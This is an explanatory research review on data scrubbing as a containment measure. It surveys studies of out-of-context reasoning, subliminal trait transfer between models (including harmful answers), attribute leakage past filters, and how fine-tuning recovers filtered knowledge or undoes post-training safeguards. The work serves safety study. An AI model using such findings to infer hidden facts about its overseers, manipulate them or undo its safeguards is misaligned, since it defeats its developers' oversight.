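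### The gaps that scrubbing leaves

A learner might use the data that remains to reconstruct part of what a filter removed. Taylor and colleagues removed the proteins of elephants, manatees and their relatives from Galactica's protein data, then tested the model on those proteins. Given the sequence of one African elephant protein, a mid-sized Galactica model produced every correct keyword for the protein's function and location. The model had trained on the horse's version of the protein, which is 92 per cent identical. If a filter removed human proteins but left those of chimpanzees, a learner could describe most human proteins in the same way.

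The AI would first need a reason to think a species was missing. Pharmacology might provide one, because many drugs would best fit versions of proteins found in no species in the corpus. An evolutionary tree wouldn't, since any species can be left out without changing how the others are related.

Gaps can also mislead. Sun and David's collection had recipes for only 6 per cent of the known combinations of two metals with nitrogen, compared with 58 per cent for oxygen. They think this is mainly because chemists did much of the nitrogen work before 2000, and the program read only later papers. A learner might wrongly conclude that chemists had little interest in nitrogen compounds.

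### One abstract, line by line

The following abstract is constructed for illustration, and the drug and all its numbers are invented.

> Migraine keeps millions of people off work. At our hospital in Lyon we made compound 7, a white solid that melts at 142 °C, by stirring an amine with an acid chloride at room temperature overnight. It blocks a receptor on the blood vessels of the brain at 8 nanomolar. In rats, an oral dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight gave a peak of 10 mg per litre of blood and caused no harm over 14 days. Twenty healthy volunteers each took one 100 mg tablet after breakfast. Their blood levels peaked at 1.5 mg per litre and halved every six hours, so patients could take a tablet morning and evening.

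A filter that removed the people and kept the pharmacology might leave this:

> Stirring an amine with an acid chloride at 22 °C for 12 hours gives compound 7, a white solid that melts at 142 °C. It blocks a receptor on the blood vessels of the brain at 8 nanomolar. In rats, 10 mg per kilogram of body weight by mouth gives a peak of 10 mg per litre of blood and causes no harm over 14 days. A single dose of 100 mg gives a peak of 1.5 mg per litre, and the level halves every six hours. A suitable interval between doses is 12 hours.

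The table gives what a reader who knew the science but nothing of Earth could conclude.

| Remaining text | Possible conclusion | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring at 22 °C for 12 hours | The makers' surroundings are at about 22 °C, and their routine follows a 24-hour cycle | Weak from one paper; the temperature becomes firm after many |
| A white solid that melts at 142 °C | The makers sort substances by the light they reflect, and their temperature scale has an arbitrary zero | Fairly firm |
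| Blocks a receptor on the blood vessels of the brain | Somebody wants to change what happens in a brain | Firm |
| No harm to rats over 14 days | Rats stand in for an organism that matters more to the makers | Fairly firm |
| A single dose of 100 mg, with a peak of 1.5 mg per litre | That organism weighs about 67 kilograms | Weak from one drug, stronger from hundreds |
| An interval of 12 hours | The organism also lives by a 24-hour cycle | Weak |

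Comparing the unnamed organism with the rats gives an estimate of its mass. In the rats, a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram produces a concentration of 10 milligrams per litre, so the drug spreads as if each kilogram of rat held one litre. In the unnamed organism, 100 milligrams produces 1.5 milligrams per litre, so the drug spreads through about 67 litres. If the drug behaves the same way in both, the organism weighs about 67 kilograms, close to the 70 that the two solvent tables gave. With real drugs, an estimate from one drug could easily be several times too high or too low, because species absorb and break drugs down differently.

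Nothing in the abstract shows that the unnamed organism wrote it, and the organism could be a sheep. But papers on veterinary drugs would still name sheep, dogs and horses. Across a large corpus, one organism would stand out because the filter had removed its name everywhere and because other species were always exposed to the risks first.

The reader still couldn't tell that migraine hurts, or what sort of argument would persuade the authors.

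### Which sciences carry the most

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these amounts. They assume the filter has removed every direct reference.

| Domain | Evidence that makers exist | Evidence about their bodies and world | Evidence about how they think and choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Very strong | Very strong | Strong, especially from psychiatry and trials of placebos |
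| Biology | Strong | Strong, through related species | Some, from the choice of organisms |
| Chemistry | Strong | Moderate: air, temperature, quantities | Some, from the choice of compounds |
| Physics | Strong | Moderate: gravity, units, scale of machines | Little |
| Pure mathematics | Moderate | Very little | Some, from memory limits and taste in problems |
| Self-play in a board game | Weak to moderate | Almost none | A little, from what makes a good game |
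| Randomly generated simulations | Weak | Almost none | Almost none |

An AI trained on pure mathematics would learn less about its makers' planet than one trained on physics, but perhaps more about their minds. So developers worried mainly about manipulation shouldn't assume that the most abstract subject is the safest.

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, and humans contribute only the rules and the code that applies them. If the rules of Go take a few thousand bits to write down, the games can't reveal more than that about whoever chose the rules, no matter how many the program plays. Most of those bits describe the board and the moves. The program might still suspect a designer, because few sets of rules produce a fair and interesting contest.

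The same limit applies to random simulations if their randomness is genuine. A simulation that took its starting numbers from a computer's clock could reveal the time, as the seeds of the elliptic curves did. Ten million papers have no comparable limit, because millions of people made separate choices in writing them.

### Why removing more traces removes science

Traces of human habits would remain even if developers wrote every number in binary and replaced degrees Celsius with a unit based on physical constants. Chemists like to run reactions at round temperatures such as 100, 150 and 200 °C. In kelvins these become 373.15, 423.15 and 473.15, which are still 50 apart, and they would be evenly spaced in any other ordinary unit of temperature. To hide the pattern, developers would have to shift each temperature by a random amount, and the learner might then be unable to tell that a reaction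 works at 150 °C and fails at 160 °C.

In other cases the trace is the scientific result. If the filter also removed the 100-milligram dose from the constructed abstract, nobody could use the corpus to work out how much of the drug to give. A battery designer needs to know that the battery will sit in air containing oxygen, at a certain pressure and temperature, or the battery may catch fire.

The experiments of Jia and colleagues are a partial exception. A model trained on 370 of their random reactions predicted the outcomes of new random reactions with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained on 467 reactions that people had chosen. Although testing on random reactions probably favoured the first model, removing people's habits from the data still seems to have improved the predictions. But this took hundreds of new experiments on a small class of materials, and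 doing the same across all of science would be very expensive.

Developers could more cheaply discard some of the popular experiments and smooth out the oddities in the rest. Sun and David's experience suggests that smoothing would be a mistake. The most useful recipes they found were rare ones that defied convention. These led them to a new hypothesis about how solids react, which they later confirmed by experiment.

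### Models trained only on scientific text

The best-documented test of what such a model learns about people is four years old and used Galactica, a model trained on 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of them from scientific papers. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. Galactica assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 67.2 per cent for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5 per cent for OPT, another general model. An unbiased model would score 50. On stereotypes about age, Galactica scored 69.0, higher than either of the other models. Overall results were similar on StereoSet, a second test where 50 is also ideal. Galactica scored 56.2, GPT-3 60.8 and OPT 59.9.

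Galactica also answered 74.3 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, not far behind OPT at 78.6 and BLOOM, another general model, at 80.0. It was much worse than OPT at recommending films (36.8 per cent against 52.6). But it scored 69.9 per cent at working out what a speaker implies, while the better of the two general models scored 53.7. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids giving false answers, it scored only 26 per cent, though OPT and BLOOM did worse. So training mostly on scientific text seems to have reduced Galactica's knowledge of popular culture but not its understanding of conversation.

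We can't judge what survives scrubbing from these scores, because Taylor and colleagues weren't trying to remove information about people. Their corpus included six million Wikipedia articles, and Galactica could name, for example, the capital of a Malaysian state. They also trained it on reading-comprehension questions and some dialogues, and did not measure the effect of these separately from that of the papers. Galactica does show that a model can learn a great deal about people from a mostly scientific corpus.

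Newer models haven't filled the gap. *ArXiv-to-Model* (Gupta, 2026) describes a model with 1.36 billion parameters, trained from scratch on scientific papers and web pages about mathematics. Gupta removed figures and references from the papers but left in mentions of people, and evaluated the model mainly on how well it predicted further scientific text. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses 1.8 million papers to continue training an existing model, whose earlier training data already included text about people.

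No one seems to have published a test for knowledge of the human world in newer science-only or mathematics-only models, or in any model trained on a scrubbed corpus. A small test would be affordable, since Gupta used two graphics processors and estimated the main training run at 5,000 to 8,000 processor-hours. It would be alarming if a model of that size inferred something about its makers, but a failure to do so would be only weak reassurance about a model capable of designing a reactor.

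## Can a model infer what its training data never states?

A filter that deletes individual sentences can't remove a fact that no single sentence states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could infer such a fact. The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset. The dataset gave distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One entry put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, and another put it north of Kinshasa. When the researchers asked which city it was, the model answered Paris.

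This ability is called *out-of-context reasoning*, which means inferring a fact from hints spread across the training data when those hints are not in the prompt. GPT-3.5 answered with no distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning, so it had probably combined the evidence during training.

The distance from one known city places the hidden city somewhere on a circle. The distance from a second narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually settles which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres so that the model couldn't match the distances to ones it had memorised. They used five hidden cities at once (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 training examples for each.

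Across ten fine-tuned versions, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong answers drawn from nearby countries. It gave the correct food an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Treutlein and colleagues set four other tasks. In one, each document reported a single flip of one of four coins, two of them fair and two biased. The biased coins favoured one side 70 per cent of the time in some models' training data and 80 per cent in others'. Telling the two biases apart with 90 per cent reliability takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine evidence from many documents.

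Every model preferred the answer "80 per cent", including those trained on the 70 per cent coins, so the preferred answer alone did not show which coins a model had been trained on. But the models trained on the 80 per cent coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of that preference to identify the training coins of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

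Another task used 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The models saw inputs and outputs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6, and then had to write the function's definition (here, divide by three and round down). They defined most of the functions correctly, and in a separate run even *x* + 883. The failures are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but almost never did so for *x* + 5, often giving *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead.

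In the parity task, each hidden variable was 0 or 1, and each document showed only whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The last task most resembles a scrubbed corpus because the data had no name for what the models had to infer. Each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, and nothing indicated that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list, they did better than the baseline but still poorly. A scrubbed corpus has no label such as "City 50337" for its makers, so a model might predict their habits very well without being able to report anything about them.

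A model might say "Paris" only because Paris is famous. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about the *other* hidden cities, and the correct answers clearly exceeded that rate. They also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did no better than the baseline on the cities, the coins or the parity task. The fine-tuned models were therefore probably not just recalling a few examples when questioned. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Treutlein and colleagues still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

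### A city the model already knew

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, as well as where Sydney and Kinshasa are, so it only had to match a position to a city it had already learned about. The instructions accompanying every example also helped by describing a company that "encodes cities around the world with a unique ID". The model therefore had both the right kind of hypothesis, that the ID stood for a city, and a list of candidates, while a model trained on scrubbed data would have neither.

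Prior knowledge could also mislead GPT-3.5. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The researchers therefore chose five very large cities, so 56 per cent is probably too high for cities in general.

Suppose a model learned only the distances between thousands of numbered points on a planet. It could work out how the points are arranged, except that the whole map could be rotated or mirrored. It could also work out the planet's size. Four points on a globe have six distances between them, but if you know the globe's size, five numbers are enough to describe their arrangement (eight coordinates, a latitude and a longitude for each point, minus three for the ways of turning the globe). The sixth distance therefore provides extra information,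 which is generally enough to determine the radius.

A model trained on scrubbed data could place points accurately on a globe, with all of them crowded onto less than a third of its surface. But it would have no way to learn that the points were cities or that one was called Paris. Fine-tuning linked a structure to a name that GPT-3.5 had learned from human text.

Later experiments mostly share this limitation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act in general as if it lived in that century. Out-of-date terminology is the sort of indirect trace that a scientific corpus contains. But the model had already read plenty of 19th-century prose, so a few bird names were enough to make it draw on that prose.

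*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models learned more from sources that had proved reliable than from others. This is a modest inference about where text comes from. It might also help a scrubbed learner, since some laboratories' measurements agree with the rest of the corpus better than others.

Out-of-context reasoning can also produce falsehoods. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on five language models and argues that the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and invented facts. The models learned very quickly to associate two things, whether or not they were related. A learner might therefore reach confident but wrong conclusions about its makers. That could make it worse at manipulating them, but it would also make its behaviour harder to predict.

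### Attributes that curators can't see

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga et al., 2019) deleted names and pronouns from online biographies and found that a classifier could still predict the subject's gender better than chance. The remaining words differed enough between men's and women's biographies for the classifier to use them.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained one network to process tweets and a second to predict the author's race, gender or age from the first network's internal numbers. They also trained the first network to hide these attributes, until the second did no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the same internal numbers predicted the attributes well above chance. Developers who test a scrubbed corpus with a single detector could similarly miss information that another model could recover.

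Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On chest X-rays, the networks ranked a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member with a probability between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

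Gichoya and colleagues then searched for the feature the networks used to identify race. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and some signal remained even at four by four pixels. They also kept their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that people could no longer see any anatomy. Blacking out part of the image would not have removed the trace, and the researchers never identified what it was.

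Later studies have complicated this result. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks can predict race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but rely mostly on what surrounds the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images. A curator checking these scans would naturally look at the heart and could miss the surrounding cues.

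*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found weaker results in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were poorer and carried over badly to other hospitals. The networks seemed to predict race by detecting other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups. This is important for medicine because race may not be visible in the heart itself, but it matters less for scrubbing, since a model can still infer a removed attribute from characteristics correlated with it.

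A learner trained on scrubbed data would lack the labels that all these classifiers had. Gichoya and colleagues gave their networks thousands of images labeled with each patient's race, and the biographies and tweets were labeled too. Training corrected each classifier when its answer didn't match the label, which steered it toward the relevant pattern. These experiments therefore show that the information was present and that a learner could extract it with labels, but a learner without them might never separate that pattern from thousands of others.

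A model might still learn to represent an unstated attribute if doing so helped with another task. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) offers a partial test. A network trained to predict race from mammograms scored 0.95, while networks first trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race scored only about 0.8. So learning to measure density didn't capture all the information about race. Because the adaptation used race labels, even the 0.8 doesn't show how much the networks had learned about race from the density training alone.

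### Traits that pass through filtered data

Nobody could scrub ten million papers by hand, so developers would probably have a language model rewrite them. That model would have learned from human text, and some of what it had learned might enter the corpus even if every sentence it wrote was about superconductors.

The evidence that a model can infer what its training data never states comes from *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the main study in *Nature* in April 2026. They told GPT-4.1, the *teacher*, to love owls, for example, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the *student*, on these numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or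 tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite.

In a more worrying version of the experiment, the teacher gave harmful answers. Its students also began giving harmful answers, though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud says that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which of them are linked to a trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some related references. That is a reasonable concern for text, but it is hard to see how a list of three-digit numbers could contain references to owls.

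Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting as the same model. In a simplified version, the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. For any prompt, this shifts the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student learns to copy that output by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this step and Δ is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which is never negative. Learning to copy the teacher's number sequences therefore also moves the student towards the teacher in general, and the student may acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the student started with different parameters, the step might not move it towards the teacher.

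The original experiments fitted this theory, since the effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is essential. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, go further, attributing the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own numbers unchanged. When they trained all the numbers, the effect disappeared. The effect was also fragile. One group of students named wolves 50 per cent of the time when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but only 13 per cent without them, close to the 9 per cent of an untrained model.

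Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that neither condition is strictly necessary. They found the effect in a small model when they trained all its numbers, and between models that differed in starting numbers, training data, size and design. However, the effect was usually much weaker. The table gives their results for number sequences. A student counts as affected if its preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student.

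| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, but different starting numbers and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The students in these experiments had all been trained on ordinary human text, so they already had some concept of a dog or a bear. Tang and colleagues also tested students from very early in training. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, those 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run acquired almost none of the teacher's bias, even when it was strong. Those at 4,000 steps had begun to acquire it. Perhaps they first had to learn what a bear was, though nobody has shown this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of these tests can't distinguish a student that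 has acquired the teacher's preference for owls from one that is merely more likely to mention them.

### What a rewriting model could leave behind

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) came closest to testing a rewritten corpus. They told a small version of GPT-4.1 to love an animal and then to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how a microscope works. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser, and eagles 11 points more often. The difference was two or three points for elephants and wolves, and could have been due to chance for owls. The effect on dolphins was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

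*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys such signals. The two findings are probably compatible, because a neutral model may erase the bias when it paraphrases a biased model's text, whereas a biased paraphraser adds its own. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student throughout, so their result is weak evidence about a different kind of learner.

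A scrubbed learner couldn't start as a copy of the rewriting model, because that copy would already know about people. It would have to start from random weights, and Tang and colleagues' evidence suggests that subliminal learning would then be weak. The learner would also have no concept of an owl for a love of owls to attach to. It would still be sensible to train it only on the rewritten text, not on the rewriter's word probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, such probabilities carried a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the text mentioned no bears.

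Ordinary imitation seems a bigger danger than subliminal learning. Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so chatbots learn which explanations people find clear and convincing. If a chatbot rewrote ten million papers, the new model would train on ten million examples of prose shaped by human approval. It could pick up that style without inferring that anyone approves of it, just as it could pick up mathematicians' taste from published proofs. The original papers also reflect human tastes, but a single rewriter would apply the same taste to every page.

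Having the model only choose which passages to keep would reduce this problem but might not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a small model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from 740,000, where each pair marks one answer as better. The model picked the pairs that best fitted an instruction to be, for instance, sycophantic. Training on the selected pairs made other models more sycophantic, including models of different designs, even though nobody had rewritten the answers. The researchers were trying to pass on a trait, so a filter that looks only for mentions of people would presumably have a much smaller effect, but its choices would still follow a human idea of what counts as being about people.

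### Models that never read about people

The experiments most relevant to a learner that has seen nothing of the human world are those on models that started with random weights and learned only from a narrow body of data. Few such experiments exist, and they support different conclusions.

The strongest evidence that a model can make such inferences, and so the most worrying for its developers, comes from *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan et al., 2019). The researchers trained a simple program on 3.3 million scientific abstracts. It gave each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts got similar lists. Nobody taught it chemistry or labelled the data, yet the lists for the chemical elements fell into a pattern much like the periodic table. The researchers also ranked materials by how close their lists were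 to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. When they used only abstracts from before a given year, the highest-ranked materials were about eight times as likely as a random one to be studied for that property within the next five years.

So a program far simpler than a modern language model found structure that no abstract stated explicitly, in the kind of text a scrubbed learner would read. But millions of sentences named the elements, whereas a scrubber would have removed the names of people and places. Recognising the pattern as the periodic table also required chemists.

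*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) has since measured how much such simple word statistics hold in ordinary text. A formula that used only the average of the number lists for the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates. The same method usually identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in stories written under instructions never to name the emotion. But Barenholtz fitted these formulas to known coordinates and emotions, so they have the same limitation as the X-ray networks, and the number lists also came from text full of references to people.

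*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives the best reason to doubt that a model will learn what produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, only on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits very accurately, even in systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that had learned the law of gravity, but the transformer predicted the wrong forces. The formula that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

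The transformer seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for orbits and little else. If that is typical, a model trained on scrubbed data might learn the habits of the people who made the data without learning the reasons for them. Those people also affect the data much less directly than gravity affects an orbit.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave it continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton had. Those positions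 don't show the whole curve, so the network had to predict the next one another way, and under Newton's laws the last two are enough to determine it.

Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted the network to find, but nobody would design a scrubbed learner to discover its makers. Smaller experiments also suggest that a model needs some help. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), 45 tiny networks learned sequences in which one variable influenced two others. In one context, they were never trained to predict that variable after both of its effects had appeared. They still predicted it there far better than chance, but they had seen it in other contexts. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that transformers could join facts they had learned separately from artificial data if the prompt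 included a few worked examples showing the order of the steps.

Developers will still want a model trained on scrubbed data to be good at science, which means it must prefer compact explanations to long lists of shortcuts. Small, fairly general changes turned a model that merely fit curves into something like a physicist. Similar changes might also lead a model trained on ten million papers to explain them by inferring the beings who wrote them.

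## How well has removing a subject from training data worked?

Researchers have removed whole subjects from training data, trained new models on the rest and tested them. The models usually showed very little knowledge of the missing subject, and these results are the best evidence that scrubbing could work.

### How a filter works

A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter them in stages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to remove text related to biological weapons. They had a language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and list the key terms. A program then searched the corpus for the terms on this *blocklist* and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This search is quick and takes little compute. About 92 per cent of documents passed.

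A blocklist can flag harmless documents, such as a news story about food poisoning that contains two listed terms. In the fuller version of the method, the program passes flagged documents to a *classifier*, a small language model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled examples. Because it read only the flagged documents, it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model. Developers also have to choose a threshold for the classifier. A stricter threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text.

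Even a very good filter misses a lot in a large corpus. Ten million papers with a hundred direct references to people in each (authors, universities, cited names, the word "we") contain a billion in total. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them leaves a million, or one for every ten papers. It would have to catch 99.9999 per cent to leave only a thousand. Two filters in a row would achieve this if each caught 99.9 per cent and their mistakes were unrelated. But a reference odd enough to get past the first filter will often get past the second. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 500,000 references remain.

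Real filters miss much more than this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medicine from a corpus using a classifier that scored 0.894 on a measure combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. If its precision and recall were about equal, it missed roughly one medical token in ten, though some of these apparent misses were probably errors in the labels, which a program had generated. At that rate, a filter would leave about a hundred million of a billion references to people.

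Developers can also misjudge how good their filter is. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about weapons of mass destruction. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the detectors on harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. A large model that followed a written definition of harmful content did best. But when they added it as a second step in filtering real data, a model trained on the result did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A smaller classifier, which had come second on the invented examples, did reduce the trained model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A developer who tests a filter on made-up references to people could misjudge it for the same reason.

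### Removing text about weapons

Chen and colleagues filtered the training data with the smaller classifier, which reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The effect is modest, but the unfiltered model's advantage was only 8.7 points. They found no significant loss on tests of other subjects.

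O'Brien and colleagues got a much stronger result. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the biological text. They also tested the models more carefully. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the standard test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

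They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid one such safeguard but left the filtered models as ignorant of the subject as before. This suggests that safeguards added later mostly hide knowledge that a filtered model never acquires.

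The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, putting the relevant abstract before each question. The models answered well because they were trained on plenty of general biology, which let them interpret abstracts on the part that had been removed. A model trained on nothing about people would probably interpret less of a page about them, but it could still reason from the page.

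O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the removed subject to make the models know even less about it, but the models often scored higher. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess. So anyone scrubbing data should be careful about replacing people with invented creatures, because the replacements could teach the model what sort of thing is missing.

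### Removing medicine word by word

The medical study comes closer than the weapons experiments to what a scrubber would have to do, because its filter could remove one sentence about salmonella from a gardening article and leave the rest. In one version, the researchers replaced each medical token with a blank marker. In another, the model could read the medical tokens but never learned to predict them.

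In one study, researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping as much biology as possible. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When the models had to answer users' health questions in full, they often produced nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

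The researchers measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then worked out how much computing power an ordinary model would need to do equally well. For the largest model with blanked-out tokens, an ordinary model would need only about one 7,000th of the computing power, which they described as a 7,000-fold slowdown. Deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold.

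In these experiments, the computing power needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so the figure probably depends on extending a trend line. The direction of the trend is clear, though, because the slowdown grew steadily with model size. The filter had this effect even though it missed perhaps a tenth of the medical tokens. Learning medicine evidently takes a lot of medical text, more than the filter let through.

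In other cases, models have learned from small remnants of a subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. The medical study warns that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might master a subject from the few examples a filter misses. It tested no models above 1.8 billion parameters. The study also found that errors in the labels made filtering much less effective, and that the first few errors did the most damage. A stricter threshold could compensate, but the model would learn somewhat less about everything else.

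The researchers also trained a simple detector on the filtered models' internal numbers to tell medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well as on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The researchers think the models could distinguish text like their training data from other text. The models couldn't reliably tell neurology from infectious disease, so they seem to have identified medical text only as unfamiliar. A scrubbed learner might similarly notice that its first paragraph about people was unfamiliar without understanding it.

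Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how quickly a model can make up for missing medical text. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which held 20 per cent of all tokens, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The largest model, which had already trained on some 20 billion tokens, needed only about 100,000 more, roughly the length of a novel.

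This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which depends a good deal on vocabulary and style. A model can probably pick up the way doctors write long before it learns much medicine. This suggests that a model trained on scrubbed data could adapt to human writing quickly, even if it took far longer to learn much about humans.

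Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Removing individual tokens, without the reversed steps, raised the number to only 230,000.

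The method would be a strange choice for hiding people's existence from a model, because the model would have to train on descriptions of people. To get worse at predicting that text, it has to process it, and the changes to its weights depend on what the text contains. This doesn't matter to developers who only want a model to be bad at medicine.

### Models that stop at a date

Historians and economists sometimes want a model that has no information about events after a certain year, so that hindsight can't affect its answers. Such models are a good test of filtering because the subject to be removed, everything that happened later, is as broad as humanity and turns up in unexpected places.

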